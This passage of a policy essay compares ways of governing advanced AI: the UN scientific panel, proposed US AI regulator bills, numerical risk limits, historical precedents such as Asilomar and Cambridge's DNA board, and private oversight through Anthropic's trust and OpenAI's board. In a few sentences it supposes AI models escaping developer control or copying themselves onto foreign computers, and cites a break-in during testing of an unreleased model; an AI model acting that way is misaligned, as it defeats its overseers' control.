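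The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a wider mandate. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and invited applications. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 of them, and in February 2026 the Assembly appointed all 40 for three years.

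The United States demanded a recorded vote on the General Assembly's appointment of the AI panel. Euronews (2026) reported that 117 countries, including Russia and China, voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, a UN account of the meeting, records the objection that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. The panel nevertheless includes two Americans, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

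The panel published a 59-page preliminary report on 1 July 2026. UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) lists the report's seven subjects, including security, the economy, farming, culture and child safety. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* says one of the report's main warnings was that countries would not share AI's benefits fairly unless governments invested in infrastructure, skills and cooperation. The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, concentrates on the dangers of the most capable systems. A body that answers to nearly every country will focus more on poor countries' lack of computers and less on rogue AI, so how governments choose the experts also affects which problems the experts study.

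| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose its leaders or members? | Member governments, by election | The British government chose the chair | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Do governments approve the text? | Yes, line by line in the summary | No, but they comment on drafts | No |
| How often does it report? | Every five to seven years | About once a year | Once a year |
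| Can it make rules? | No | No | No |

The weakness of all three is that governments can ignore them.

### The regulators proposed in Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three proposals for a regulator whose decisions would bind companies. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would put the regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

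| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | Most distinctive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Private verifiers | No binding federal safety standards, but emergency orders |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Private verifiers | Approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limits on how fast AI capabilities may grow |

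The original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan introduced in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte, does well on Tucker's conditions about tools, oversight and emergencies. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewing it would require a new written finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order and a report twice a year.

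The bill does worse on having a clear goal. Verifiers would judge whether a company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. Private groups applying to be verifiers would propose their own tests, and an official would decide whether these were adequate. The groups would therefore decide much of what "acceptable" means. They would have to be independent of the AI industry and report their funding, but a non-profit that depends on Coefficient Giving could meet both requirements.

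An earlier draft left even more to officials. A federal centre would have set the acceptable level of risk together with the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner.

Under the MONITOR Act, a company would need permission to release an advanced model, whereas a FRONTIER emergency order would require the government to show that a model was dangerous. A permission requirement is simple and therefore easy to describe in law, but each refusal would protect some people and deny others something useful, such as a better way of diagnosing cancer. To meet Tucker's second condition, Congress would have to write the grounds for refusal into the law instead of letting the regulator weigh those interests case by case.

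The SAFE AI Act would give officials the most power. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises strong oversight and due process, and says emergency orders would be limited to serious and immediate dangers. Those parts fit Tucker's conditions well, but the power to limit how fast AI improves fits them only if Congress sets the limit. Different groups would want different speeds, and Tucker would leave that choice to people voters can remove from office.

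Hashim and colleagues think the bill's biggest problem is delay, since most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Emergency powers would start almost at once, so for more than a year the regulator could stop a model while most of the ordinary rules were not yet in force.

Tucker wrote his conditions for agencies that politicians cannot direct from day to day, and none of these regulators would have that independence. Under the July FRONTIER text, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the official in charge, and the president can dismiss the Secretary. This gives voters more control, but the regulator could not credibly promise to keep strict rules if the president wanted looser ones. In addition, the Commerce Department's main job is to promote American business.

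### Can Congress define an acceptable risk of extinction?

Legislatures have set numerical limits on deadly risks before. In 2017 the Netherlands introduced new legal standards for its flood defences, which aim to keep each resident's risk of dying in a flood at or below 1 in 100,000 a year. Engineers can calculate from that limit how high and strong a dike must be, because they have long records of storms and river levels.

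Congress could write the same figure into a law on AI, but it would mean something different. Floods that killed 1 in 100,000 people every year would leave nearly everyone alive, whereas a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction would most likely kill nobody but could kill everyone. Congress would also have to decide whether the limit applied to each model or to the whole industry. If companies released 20 models a year and each carried that risk separately, the chance of extinction over 50 years would be about 1%.

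The FRONTIER Act relies on comparing benefits with risks instead of setting a numerical limit on risk. Suppose a new model would bring $200 billion in benefits, and the regulator values each life at $10 million, close to the figure US agencies use. If the model has a 1 in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, or $80 billion, and the regulator should allow it. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $800 billion and the regulator should refuse, but nobody can measure the difference between those two probabilities.

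The answer also depends on which people the regulator counts. A regulator who counted future people would refuse the model at either probability, and one who counted only Americans would allow it at both. The bill's definition leaves these questions open, so an official or a private verifier would have to answer them. The American Interest warns that Congress may pretend that delegation solves a conflict between goals when it only moves it elsewhere.

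Congress has delegated vague safety goals before. It told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to ensure "adequate protection" of the public, and in 1986 the commission itself set numerical targets for how much risk a reactor may add to the lives of people nearby. Nuclear inspectors can examine the pumps and valves whose failure would cause an accident, but researchers don't yet know which parts of an AI system to inspect.

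"Acceptable extinction risk" therefore fails Tucker's first condition. A legislature can write the phrase into a law but cannot check whether the regulator has achieved it, because statisticians cannot measure extinction risk the way Britain measures inflation every month.

Congress could delegate narrower goals that people can check. For example, it could require tests showing that a model can't help amateurs make a biological weapon, or require that a company be able to shut its model down within an hour. Legislators would decide which dangers to test for and how much delay to accept, and experts would design and run the tests. The public could then accept a safeguard without having to agree on how likely the danger is.

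However, narrow goals can fail to cover the danger. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. Regulators need some power to update the rules, and Congress needs a practical way to reject the updates.

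### When public bodies fail

A public mandate does not make a body independent or competent. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. AI regulators would be tempted to delegate in the same way, because the companies they oversee employ many of the people who understand the technology. Many of the rest work in the AI safety field, which already supplies staff to government institutes.

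Politicians can also replace experts whose conclusions they dislike. In 2001 an ExxonMobil lobbyist sent the White House a memo asking whether the United States could have Robert Watson, the IPCC's outspoken chair, replaced. The following year the Bush administration backed a rival candidate, Rajendra Pachauri, who beat Watson 76 votes to 49. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC. His administration had already renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

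Trump's government has also shown how officials can control AI without any of Tucker's safeguards. An executive order of 2 June 2026 stated that nothing in its section on reviewing new models authorised mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the department for its legal authority, technical evidence and criteria, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). In August five Democratic senators were still pressing for answers about standards that *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026) called opaque.

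The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps amount to an unacknowledged licensing system. The officials involved had a public mandate, but a company cannot effectively contest a decision if it doesn't know the standard, and voters can't judge whether the decision protected them. The July FRONTIER text would have partly addressed this by making its emergency orders the only way federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

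A foundation may support the same research through several changes of government, as defenders of private funding can point out. That is a good reason to have independent critics, including donor-funded ones, but not a good reason to let them decide when a regulator fails.

Even an excellent American regulator would answer to only about 4% of the world's people. The UN panel answers to many more governments, but it has no power to stop a company. Until some body has both a wide mandate and real power, separate national regulators can at least check one another. After a second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the plane two days before the United States, and the European Union one day before. A country that distrusted an American decision about an AI model could likewise ban the model's sale, but a ban would not protect anyone from a model that had escaped its developers' control.

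## What happened when scientists and foundations acted without a mandate?

Governments created the IPCC and the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, so those experts had a mandate from the start. But scientists or donors acted first in genetic engineering, global health, research on cooling the planet, and nuclear security, and a public body took over later or not at all.

### Biologists pause their own experiments

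In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 another biologist, Robert Pollack, called Berg to object, and Berg later postponed that part of the work.

Two years later, scientists at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the danger. The Academy's president put Berg in charge. Berg chose six colleagues, and the group met for a single day in April 1974. That July the group called on scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. The group also asked the National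 Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to write guidelines.

Berg's group could not ban the experiments, but it had the Academy's endorsement and its members' reputations, and those members would observe the pause they asked of other scientists. Researchers complied, though Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, wished the group had put its request "less pompously".

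The moratorium lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that Berg took suggestions but chose the roughly 150 participants himself, nearly all of them scientists. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the conference ended. The organisers wrote a statement during the last night and called for a show of hands as lunch approached. Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors of the technique, objected that he could not support a text without seeing the wording. Four or five people voted against the statement, including Cohen and James Watson, who had helped to launch the moratorium.

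The next day a new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Scientists could resume most of the work if they matched their precautions to the danger, for instance by using sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

The organisers had confined the conference to safety, leaving aside whether armies could use the technique to make weapons, whether anyone should alter human genes, and who would profit. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, points out the absence of Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and could have explained that threat.

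According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, some critics think the scientists sidelined ethics to persuade the public to leave them in control. But when many of the participants returned 25 years later, the consensus was that the meeting had succeeded only because the organisers kept to safety (Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015)). Both views may be right. The scientists could agree on containment in less than four days, and could hardly have done the same on altering human genes, but nobody else had a forum for the questions they skipped.

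Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, had sent the conference an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the technique wisely on their own. The group wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Participants received copies of the letter but never formally discussed it.

### Cambridge's citizens decide for themselves

The public got a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, because Harvard wanted to build a laboratory there at P3, the second most secure of four levels. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had spent years picking fights with Harvard, learned of the plan from a local newspaper in June 1976. After two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" halt to P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also asked for a review board.

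The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the board himself and explained how in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He approached residents "from different walks of life". He rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals, and a panel of biologists because they would already have made up their minds.

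The nine residents Sullivan named to the DNA review panel included a nun on the staff of a hospital board, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a doctor and a former mayor (Cramer, *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*). A lottery would have produced a less well-connected group. Sullivan wanted unbiased members, but Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University scholar on the panel, was aligned with Science for the People, as Scheffler points out in *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025).

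Sullivan gave the board two months, but it took four. According to Cambridge Day, members met twice a week and heard both sides as a jury would, though none of them had done biological research. In December they agreed unanimously that P3 research should go ahead, with stricter precautions than the NIH required. All P3 experiments had to use specially weakened bacteria. Laboratories also had to train their staff, check whether the bacteria were surviving in workers' bodies, and put a community representative on their safety committees.

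The board, like the scientists at Asilomar, decided that the philosophical questions about genetic engineering were outside its remit. But it insisted that decisions about risks and benefits did not belong solely to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment".

The council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a total ban (Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*) and voted 9–0 in February 1977 to make the board's recommendations law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned the most dangerous experiments and set a fine of $200 a day for violations. The health commissioner could also close an offending laboratory.

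Scientists on both sides praised the board. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, said it had "exercised sober judgement", and Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed, although he thought the rule on weakened bacteria was stricter than P3 work needed (Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*). But David Baltimore, one of Asilomar's organisers, complained to his university that the city had forbidden work the NIH allowed.

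Scheffler found that a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the law. The mistake came to light in 1980, when Biogen, a biotechnology company, asked about opening a laboratory. Biogen helped the city revive and extend the rules. According to an internal document, "the battle [...] has been fought" in Cambridge, whereas nobody knew what neighbouring cities would do. By 2024 ninety communities around Boston had similar rules, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies.

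### The Gates Foundation at the World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO) is a UN agency that answers to its member governments, but much of its money comes from elsewhere. The Gates Foundation supplied 9.5% of the WHO's revenue from 2010 to 2023. Between 2000 and 2024, the foundation gave the WHO 640 grants worth $5.5 billion, which the WHO had to spend on projects the foundation defined (CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues*).

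In 2023 the foundation gave $356 million, or 13%, of the $2.75 billion the WHO received in voluntary contributions, according to KEI's *WHO donors in 2023*. Only the United States gave more, at $368 million. The American withdrawal from the WHO took effect in January 2026, so if the remaining donors kept to their 2023 levels, a private foundation would now be the largest voluntary contributor.

Nobody elected the foundation's trustees, but governments created the funding gap that the foundation filled. Governments' compulsory dues, which the WHO can spend on whatever its members jointly decide, covered 16% of its budget in 2020–21. According to the study behind the 9.5% figure, subjects donors like get more money than they need while others go short. The study attributes this to governments' failure to raise their dues over four decades (BMJ Group's *World Health Organization’s priorities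 shaped by its reliance on grants*). In 2022 members agreed to increase dues to half of the core budget by 2030–31, according to the WHO.

The best-known objection came from Arata Kochi, the head of the WHO's malaria programme. In late 2007 he wrote to the director-general that the foundation's money had locked many leading malaria scientists into a "cartel", with each one's funding tied to the others' (The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *United Nations Health Official Criticizes Gates Foundation* (2008)). He said it was becoming hard to find independent reviewers because these scientists all had an interest in protecting one another's work. He also feared that the foundation would push the WHO to base its recommendations on research the foundation favoured. Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health work, denied that it held scientists captive and said it encouraged outside review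 (The New York Times' *Gates Foundation’s Influence Criticized*).

Kochi had a stake in the dispute because he was also defending his own agency's role. He named a real danger, but press accounts of his memo do not identify a bad recommendation that resulted from the foundation's money. Global Health Watch criticized the foundation's choice of diseases, complaining that it gave heavily to malaria and HIV and almost nothing to chronic illnesses such as heart disease.

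The foundation's defenders point to lives saved. The WHO estimates that malaria control prevented about 12.7 million deaths between 2000 and 2023, and foundation money helped develop the first malaria vaccine, which the WHO recommended in 2021. Governments and other donors paid for much of the same work, so nobody can say exactly how many of those deaths the foundation prevented.

Claims of success also need outside checking. GiveWell's *Malaria "success story" questioned* (2009) relayed a complaint that Bill and Melinda Gates were repeating discredited figures for falls in child deaths in three African countries. The figures had come from Kochi himself, a public official, who in this case was no more reliable than the donors.

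Even by a conservative estimate, the foundation's results would give it strong output legitimacy, because the children it helped would probably have preferred more bed nets to a more democratic budget. But saving lives from malaria does not give the foundation a right to decide how much the WHO spends on heart disease.

### Harvard's balloon

Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight back into space to cool the Earth. Two Harvard professors, Frank Keutsch and David Keith, wanted to release a kilogram or two of mineral dust from a high-altitude balloon and measure how it behaved. They called the experiment SCoPEx. Donors to the Harvard programme that supported their research included Bill Gates and Coefficient Giving.

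In 2019 Harvard appointed an outside committee to advise on whether the experiment should go ahead, and under what conditions (DSG). No government had asked for the committee. It reported to the university and the research team, so its authority came from the institution it was overseeing.

The team planned to test its equipment in June 2021 on a first flight from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, without releasing any dust. That February the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, joined three Swedish environmental groups in an open letter against the flight. They complained that the team had arranged it without consulting the Saami or the Swedish government. They also feared that the technology could have catastrophic side effects and would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

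The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, cancelled the flight. According to the Keutsch Group, the committee recommended suspending any flights in Sweden until the public there, including Indigenous people, had been able to take part, and the researchers agreed. The balloon never flew, and Harvard announced the end of the project in March 2024. Harvey (2024), in *Harvard shuts down geoengineering experiment*, blamed opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents. Keith's move to the University of Chicago in 2023 may also have played a part.

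The flight itself posed almost no danger, but the objectors were trying to stop a first step towards changing the whole planet's climate. The researchers' assurances about one balloon did not address that objection. No existing body could have given permission for the larger project. *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?*, written by members of the committee, argues that setting standard or central rules for such research in advance would reduce these conflicts. The committee's final report advised future projects to consult the public as early as possible and not to guess what local people would worry about (Scientific American).

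Harvard's team gave up after submitting to oversight, but companies with less oversight have carried on. In 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets released sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico without asking permission, and the Mexican government responded by announcing a ban. Another company, Stardust, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own reflective particles.

### MacArthur leaves nuclear security

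The MacArthur Foundation had funded work on nuclear dangers since the 1980s. In early 2021 it announced that it would stop. By its own estimate, it provided about 45% of the philanthropic money for non-profits in the field, most of them American. It had given them $100 million between 2015 and 2020 (MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*). It offered a final $30 million over three years.

MacArthur had full authority to stop its funding because the money was its own. Its recent strategy aimed to reduce the use of bomb-grade materials, but an evaluation it had commissioned found no clear route from that strategy to the results it wanted. Grantees warned that their small field would struggle, but they could not vote on the decision or appeal it. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* found interviewees "uniformly grateful" for the foundation's past support. They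 may well have been sincere, though people looking for new donors also have reason to avoid criticizing a previous one.

The damage seems to have been serious but less than the headline share suggests. Toma (2022) expected a funding gap of about $5 million a year after 2023, while MacArthur had been giving roughly $17 million a year. New funders explain part of the difference. One was Longview Philanthropy, so some nuclear researchers came to depend on the AI safety field's donors instead of MacArthur. According to the MacArthur Foundation's own evaluation, many of the main organisations made progress towards stable finances, but the programme ended at "a sensitive moment" of heightened global risk.

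### The cases on the five tests

| | Asilomar | Cambridge board | Gates Foundation at the WHO | SCoPEx | MacArthur's exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | The National Academy, a private body that advises the government | An elected council | Its trustees, with the WHO's agreement | Harvard | Its own board |
| Who could remove or overrule it? | The NIH | The council | The WHO could refuse a grant | Harvard, or any launch site | Nobody outside |
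| Were its reasons public? | Yes, once the meeting ended | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Could affected people contest it? | Barely | Yes, at hearings | Only through their governments | Yes, but late | No |
| Could mistakes be undone? | The rules could, an escaped organism perhaps not | As for Asilomar | Slowly | Yes, for one small flight | Not easily, once experts had left |

The Cambridge board does best on the tests and MacArthur's exit does worst. But the tests matter less for MacArthur, because a foundation that stops giving doesn't force anyone to obey it, and few people would want a law requiring donors to give forever. The better criticism is that governments let independent work on nuclear war depend so heavily on one foundation.

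### Where the comparisons with AI break down

Asilomar is AI researchers' favourite precedent. The Future of Life Institute held its 2017 meeting on AI principles at the same conference centre. In both fields, people close to the work warned of a danger before it had caused a disaster, and a small group chose whom to invite.

The biologists, however, could stop, because most of them worked in universities on public grants and risked little by waiting, except perhaps priority over a rival. When the institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company paused, and any that did would have risked losing customers and investors. NIH rules would not have solved this problem even in biology, because they applied only to laboratories with federal money. Congress never passed a law to cover private companies, which is partly why Cambridge's ordinance mattered.

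The technology also moved faster in the AI case. Cambridge passed its law about 31 months after Berg's group called for a moratorium, and California enacted SB 53 about 30 months after the 2023 letter. In those periods, biologists worked under a moratorium or interim rules, while AI companies released more capable models. Biologists also had time to learn that some fears were exaggerated. By 1977 they had largely dismissed the idea that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could start an epidemic. With AI, safety evidence about one model may not apply to its successor a few months later.

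A city can inspect a laboratory and its drains. It can also refuse a data centre, but a company can train its AI model elsewhere and sell it to the city's residents over the internet. Biological containment was imperfect too. In 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of harmless engineered bacteria down a sink. Unlike those bacteria, an AI model might be able to copy itself onto computers in another country.

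The criticism in Kochi's memo applies more closely to AI safety than to malaria research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has taken advice from groups it also funds, and a researcher who criticises work backed by Coefficient Giving may need Coefficient's money next year. Pointing to lives saved is a weaker defence in AI safety, because health officials can count malaria deaths but nobody can count extinctions that did not happen. AI companies might also welcome having fewer critics if AI safety funders withdrew, whereas no industry would gain if the Gates Foundation left malaria research.

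SCoPEx and AI both raise the problem of how to ask people all over the world for permission. SCoPEx needed a launch site, so one refusal could stop it, whereas an AI company can release a model worldwide without asking a comparable local partner. As a result, a harmless test balloon faced tougher public scrutiny than many AI models have.

MacArthur's exit is a fair warning about relying on one donor, since Coefficient's share of AI safety grants is larger than MacArthur's was in the nuclear field. But AI safety researchers who lose their grants can often continue the same research at an AI company, whereas nuclear analysts usually can't do so at a company that makes warheads. If Coefficient left, AI safety researchers might therefore stay in the field but no longer be independent of the companies.

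### How private initiatives became public policy

Berg's proposals gained public authority when the NIH adopted them, but that did not make people accept them. Fredrickson, a former NIH director, describes about five years of hearings, court cases and local fights after Asilomar. Many people outside biology had learned of the danger and the scientists' solution at the same time.

Cambridge settled its dispute because opponents of the research had a chance of winning. The council had already halted the research, and the board was free to recommend a ban. The city's rules also addressed the worries of people who lived near the laboratories or worked in them. In Kiruna, by contrast, the researchers had picked a date and a launch site before consulting the Saami, who could reasonably suspect that the main decision had already been made.

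In nuclear security, MacArthur supported work that led to the Nunn–Lugar programme of 1991, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The researchers supplied the idea, and Congress approved and funded it, so MacArthur could not end the programme by leaving the field later. This is close to Reich's picture of a foundation that tries out an idea and leaves voters to decide whether to adopt it.

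Luck and money also helped. No epidemic started in a Cambridge laboratory, and if one had, people might now remember the review board as amateurs who let it happen. Vellucci, once the research's loudest critic, came to welcome biotechnology companies for their jobs and taxes. Prosperity can explain why people stopped objecting, but the city's right to decide came from the council's vote.

In each success, a public body also had some power over the people it needed to influence. The NIH could withhold grants, and Cambridge could close a laboratory. AI companies do not need research grants, and voluntary principles will bind only those that choose to follow them, so the public body must be able to pass or enforce a law.

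Companies may accept such a law more readily than their lobbyists suggest, since Biogen preferred Cambridge's strict rules to the uncertainty about rules in neighbouring communities. But Biogen also helped rewrite Cambridge's rules. It objected to an annual public review of its permit, and the city settled for an annual inspection instead.

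## Can private trustees and evaluators oversee AI companies for the public?

Congress has not created a regulator for advanced AI, so private bodies do some of the work one might do. A trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors, a charity controls OpenAI, and non-profit evaluators such as METR test AI models and examine how companies manage the models' dangers. The companies present these arrangements as protection for people who own no shares. The strength of that protection depends on who can step in if the trustees, directors or evaluators fail to do their jobs.

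### Who controls Anthropic's trust?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance investors' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. But the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, lets only shareholders sue directors for neglecting that balance. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A town that lost its water supply to a rogue AI system could not bring such a case, though it might sue for damages on other grounds.

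Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to give the company's public purpose a stronger defender. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. They included Jason Matheny of RAND, Paul Christiano, whose research centre gave rise to METR, and Zachary Robinson, who now runs the Centre for Effective Altruism. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so nobody outside the company and the trust has a vote on who serves.

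By October 2026 only one of the original five trustees remained, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and one seat was empty. UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* lists the other current trustees as Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, and Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. None of the four made a career in AI safety, so the Trust now looks less like an offshoot of that field, but its members may have to rely on Anthropic's own staff to explain the risks. Anthropic (2026) said when it announced Bernanke's appointment that trustees hold none of its shares, so they have no financial reason to be lenient with the company.

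The Trust's power comes from a special class of stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust | Electing and removing the directors who make up a majority of the board |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of all votes, including the election of the other directors |
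| A | Public investors, among others | General shareholder matters, with one vote per share |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost nothing |

Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of them can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. This control could last for decades. It ends only 450 days after fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 consecutive days, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

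The trustees cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves, but the board can, and the trustees can replace directors who refuse. However, the Trust has not always kept its majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported on 7 October 2026 that one of the Trust's four places on the seven-member board had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Because the trustees had not filled it, they had gone about five months without a majority. The Trust had chosen three of the six remaining directors and shareholders had chosen the other three. Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

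Since the Trust began, a large enough majority of shareholders has also been able to change its powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the legal scholar John Morley and his co-authors, who call this "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. They add that the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. If the trustees neglected humanity's interests, Anthropic's investors would therefore be best placed to take them to court.

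Some way to overrule the trustees is sensible, because five people who choose their own successors could make very bad decisions. But outsiders could not judge the one Anthropic chose, because the company kept the trust agreement private for three years. It published the agreement in October 2026 as one of the 33 exhibits to its IPO filing (listed in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing in the newsletter thezvi, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. If so, the people the trustees oversee can overrule them whenever the founders and employees agree.

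The exhibits also include two irrevocable agreements that let Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, vote the shares that two charities own in the company. The charities might otherwise have used those votes to support the trustees.

Anthropic now publishes a yearly report on how well it is serving its public purpose. The contents page of the first edition (Anthropic, 2026) shows about two pages of commentary from the trustees at the end. The trustees also advise the company's leaders on major decisions, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. The commentary is the public's only regular way to learn whether the leaders listened to that advice.

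### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

Nobody has yet seen Anthropic's trustees in an open fight with its management. OpenAI's board had one in 2023 and lost.

OpenAI began as a charity, and its 2018 charter states, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests first, but humanity cannot go to court to enforce one. When OpenAI created a profit-making subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, the charity's directors, who chose their own successors, kept control of it. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had joined the board when Open Philanthropy made a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and he stayed until 2021.

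On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no details. Microsoft, the company's biggest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them also stood to lose money if a planned sale of their shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion, fell through. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had worked for or helped to run effective altruist organisations.

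A law firm that reviewed the affair concluded that the board had acted within its authority, that Altman's conduct had not required dismissal, and that worries about product safety had not caused the dispute. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The directors supposedly owed their first duty to the public, but the public never saw enough evidence to decide who was right.

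The affair shows that staff and investors can defeat directors who have the legal right to act. Anthropic's trustees would face the same pressure, and if thezvi has read the filing correctly, the founders and employees could outvote them without needing to threaten to resign. If the law firm was correct, though, the affair does not show what would happen in a dispute purely about safety. Employees might side with a board that could point to a dangerous model.

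### What two attorneys general could do

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the charity would no longer control the business. Because OpenAI had started as a charity, the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could go to court to stop this. State law makes them responsible for seeing that charities use their assets for their stated purposes. Former employees and non-profit groups urged them to intervene. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, and in October the attorneys general allowed a revised version to go ahead.

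The attorneys general imposed conditions on OpenAI. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

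On paper, OpenAI's foundation is stronger than Anthropic's Trust, which cannot halt a release on its own. But when the deal was signed, everyone on the foundation's board except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board, so the directors were mostly supervising themselves. The conditions gave OpenAI a year to find at least one more foundation director who was not on the company's board.

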